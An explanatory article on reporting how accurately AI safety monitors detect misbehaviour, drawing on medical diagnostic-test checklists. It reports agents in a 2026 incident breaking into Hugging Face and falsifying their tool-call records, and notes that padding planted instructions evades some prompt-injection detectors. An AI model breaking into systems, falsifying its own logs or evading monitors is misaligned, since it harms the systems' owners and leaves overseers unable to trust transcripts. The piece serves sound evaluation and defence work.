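| Test ready-made monitors in the same way, using their own decision rules | AlignmentCheck ranked cases well, but with Llama 3.3 more than 90% of its alerts would be false at a 2% attack rate |

The sixth row shows how much a result can depend on the labels. The researchers added the failed attacks and counted them as negatives. The detector happened to give these attacks lower suspicion scores than it gave harmless runs, so its results looked much better even though it had not changed.

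Abbasi and colleagues publish the group sizes that readers need to calculate the four counts, though they don't ask for the counts themselves. They also publish every output and score from the language-model monitor, so others can check the results or apply a different threshold.

Medicine has a more general standard, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), which lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. Item 23 is a cross-tabulation of the test's results against the reference standard. For a monitor, this is the table of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Item 24 covers the estimates of accuracy and their statistical certainty, "such as 95% confidence intervals".

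Several other items apply to monitors almost unchanged. Researchers should say whether they chose the threshold in advance or while exploring the data (item 12a), how they planned the sample size (item 18), and how they handled unclear results and missing data (items 15 and 16), which for a monitor include refusals and unreadable outputs. They should also describe how severe the disease was in the patients who had it, and what was wrong with those who didn't (items 21a and 21b). The last item guards against the common mistake of testing only on healthy people, which is like testing a monitor only on plainly harmless transcripts.

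The list has no items on precision at stated base rates or on baselines. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an extension of the list for AI, partly addresses the first. It has 18 new or modified items. Under one item on its checklist, researchers report whether the condition is distributed in the data as it would be among the people for whom the test is intended. For a monitoring benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad cases, the answer would be no.

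A checklist alone improves reporting only slightly. According to Bossuyt and colleagues, evaluations of the original 2003 STARD checklist found that studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies in the journal *European Radiology*, and fewer than one in five included the cross-tabulation. Organisers of monitoring benchmarks could improve reporting more by collecting every verdict from participants and calculating the tables themselves.

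### Scarce positives

Many developers have only a few real examples of the behaviour they want to detect. They can still report recall on those examples, since "2 of 20 detected" with a confidence interval is more informative than no recall figure.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged transcripts is a poor way to estimate a monitor's recall. Suppose monitor C reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad, and catches 80 of the bad ones. The 20 it missed are among 98,901 unflagged transcripts. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these at random has an 82% chance of finding none of the 20. If that happens, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the share of unflagged transcripts that are bad, or about 297 transcripts. C's recall could then be anywhere from 21% to 100%.

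Building positive cases is more practical than finding real ones. To create examples of sycophancy, Yang and colleagues added a misleading hint to questions with known answers. They kept only cases where the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it. This shows that the hint caused the error, but a monitor that catches such cases may not catch sycophancy that arises without an obvious hint. Evaluators should report built cases and real incidents separately, even if there are only three real incidents.

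Evaluators should also report recall separately for cases that could have caused harm. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of mildly worded requests overall, but 26% of those the model refused and only 4% of those it answered.

### Uncertain labels

Every count depends on the reference labels, and careful reviewers don't always agree on them. Sun and colleagues had reviewers check the answers for the three parts of their benchmark twice, and the reviewers reached final agreement on 92% to 94% of the items. In the invented test set, mislabeling 1% of the 980 benign transcripts could account for all ten of C's false alarms.

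Suppose a second review finds real misbehaviour in five of those ten transcripts. There are now 25 bad transcripts and 975 benign ones. C's recall rises from 80% to 84%, its FPR falls from 1.02% to 0.51%, and its precision rises from 61.5% to 81%. B missed the five newly discovered cases, so its recall falls from 10% to 8%, and its FPR stays at zero.

But reviewing only C's false alarms would favour C, because it can't reveal bad transcripts that both C and the first reviewers missed. A fair second review also covers a random sample of the transcripts C passed, and the reviewers shouldn't know which ones C flagged. STARD item 13b covers what reviewers know about a test's result, since doctors who know it may read the reference examination differently.

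Some benchmarks avoid disputes over labels by keeping only clear cases. Yang and colleagues labelled a response as specification gaming only if two experts agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier, so evaluators should report how many cases they dropped.

For some behaviours, a program can check the label. When Sun and colleagues changed the behaviour of software for their SilentSwap test, they wrote, for each change, a test that passed on the original program and failed on the altered one. These tests show that each change happened, though people may still disagree about whether it matters.

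### What a published report tells an attacker

A table of recall by type of behaviour could show an attacker which tricks a monitor misses. The four overall counts reveal much less, because they contain neither the monitor's rules nor its threshold. Developers who worry about attackers can therefore publish the overall counts and broad categories but withhold the individual patterns.

Someone outside the company should still see any results that aren't published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working within AI companies could test how accurate the monitors are and how much activity they cover. Developers don't currently disclose what fraction of their internal agents' activity they monitor. These evaluators could also test whether agents can make their activity bypass the monitor.

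Some problems with a monitor would not appear in any table of counts. During the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents learned to falsify the record of their tool calls, so the commands and outputs in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. A monitor that reads only transcripts could have excellent recall in a test and still miss misbehaviour that the transcripts don't show.

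Secrecy has drawbacks too, since buyers can't avoid a weakness they don't know about. Abbasi and colleagues published their finding that padding the planted instructions with extra text makes several simple detectors miss attacks. They argued that attackers already control the length of that text and that other evaluators should test for the effect.

### When there is room for one line

Readers who want a single number can have one of the summary scores, but a pair of fractions is almost as short:

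- Monitor B caught 2 of 20 and wrongly flagged 0 of 980.
- Monitor C caught 16 of 20 and wrongly flagged 10 of 980.

Either line lets a reader calculate the four counts, the number of flags, both rates and their intervals, the precision at any base rate, and the two baselines, so evaluators can leave them all out when space is short.

If evaluators have room for another sentence, they should name the source of the positive cases, because readers can't calculate it from the reported numbers and 80% recall on invented attacks may be weak evidence of recall on real ones. Next, they should report the unit counted and where the threshold came from, and then the number of failed outputs.

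*PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* mentions a separate short checklist for medical abstracts, STARD for Abstracts, which followed evidence that many abstracts left out essential information. Monitoring papers could use a similar checklist, since many readers will see only the abstract, where a 0% false-positive rate can easily appear on its own.
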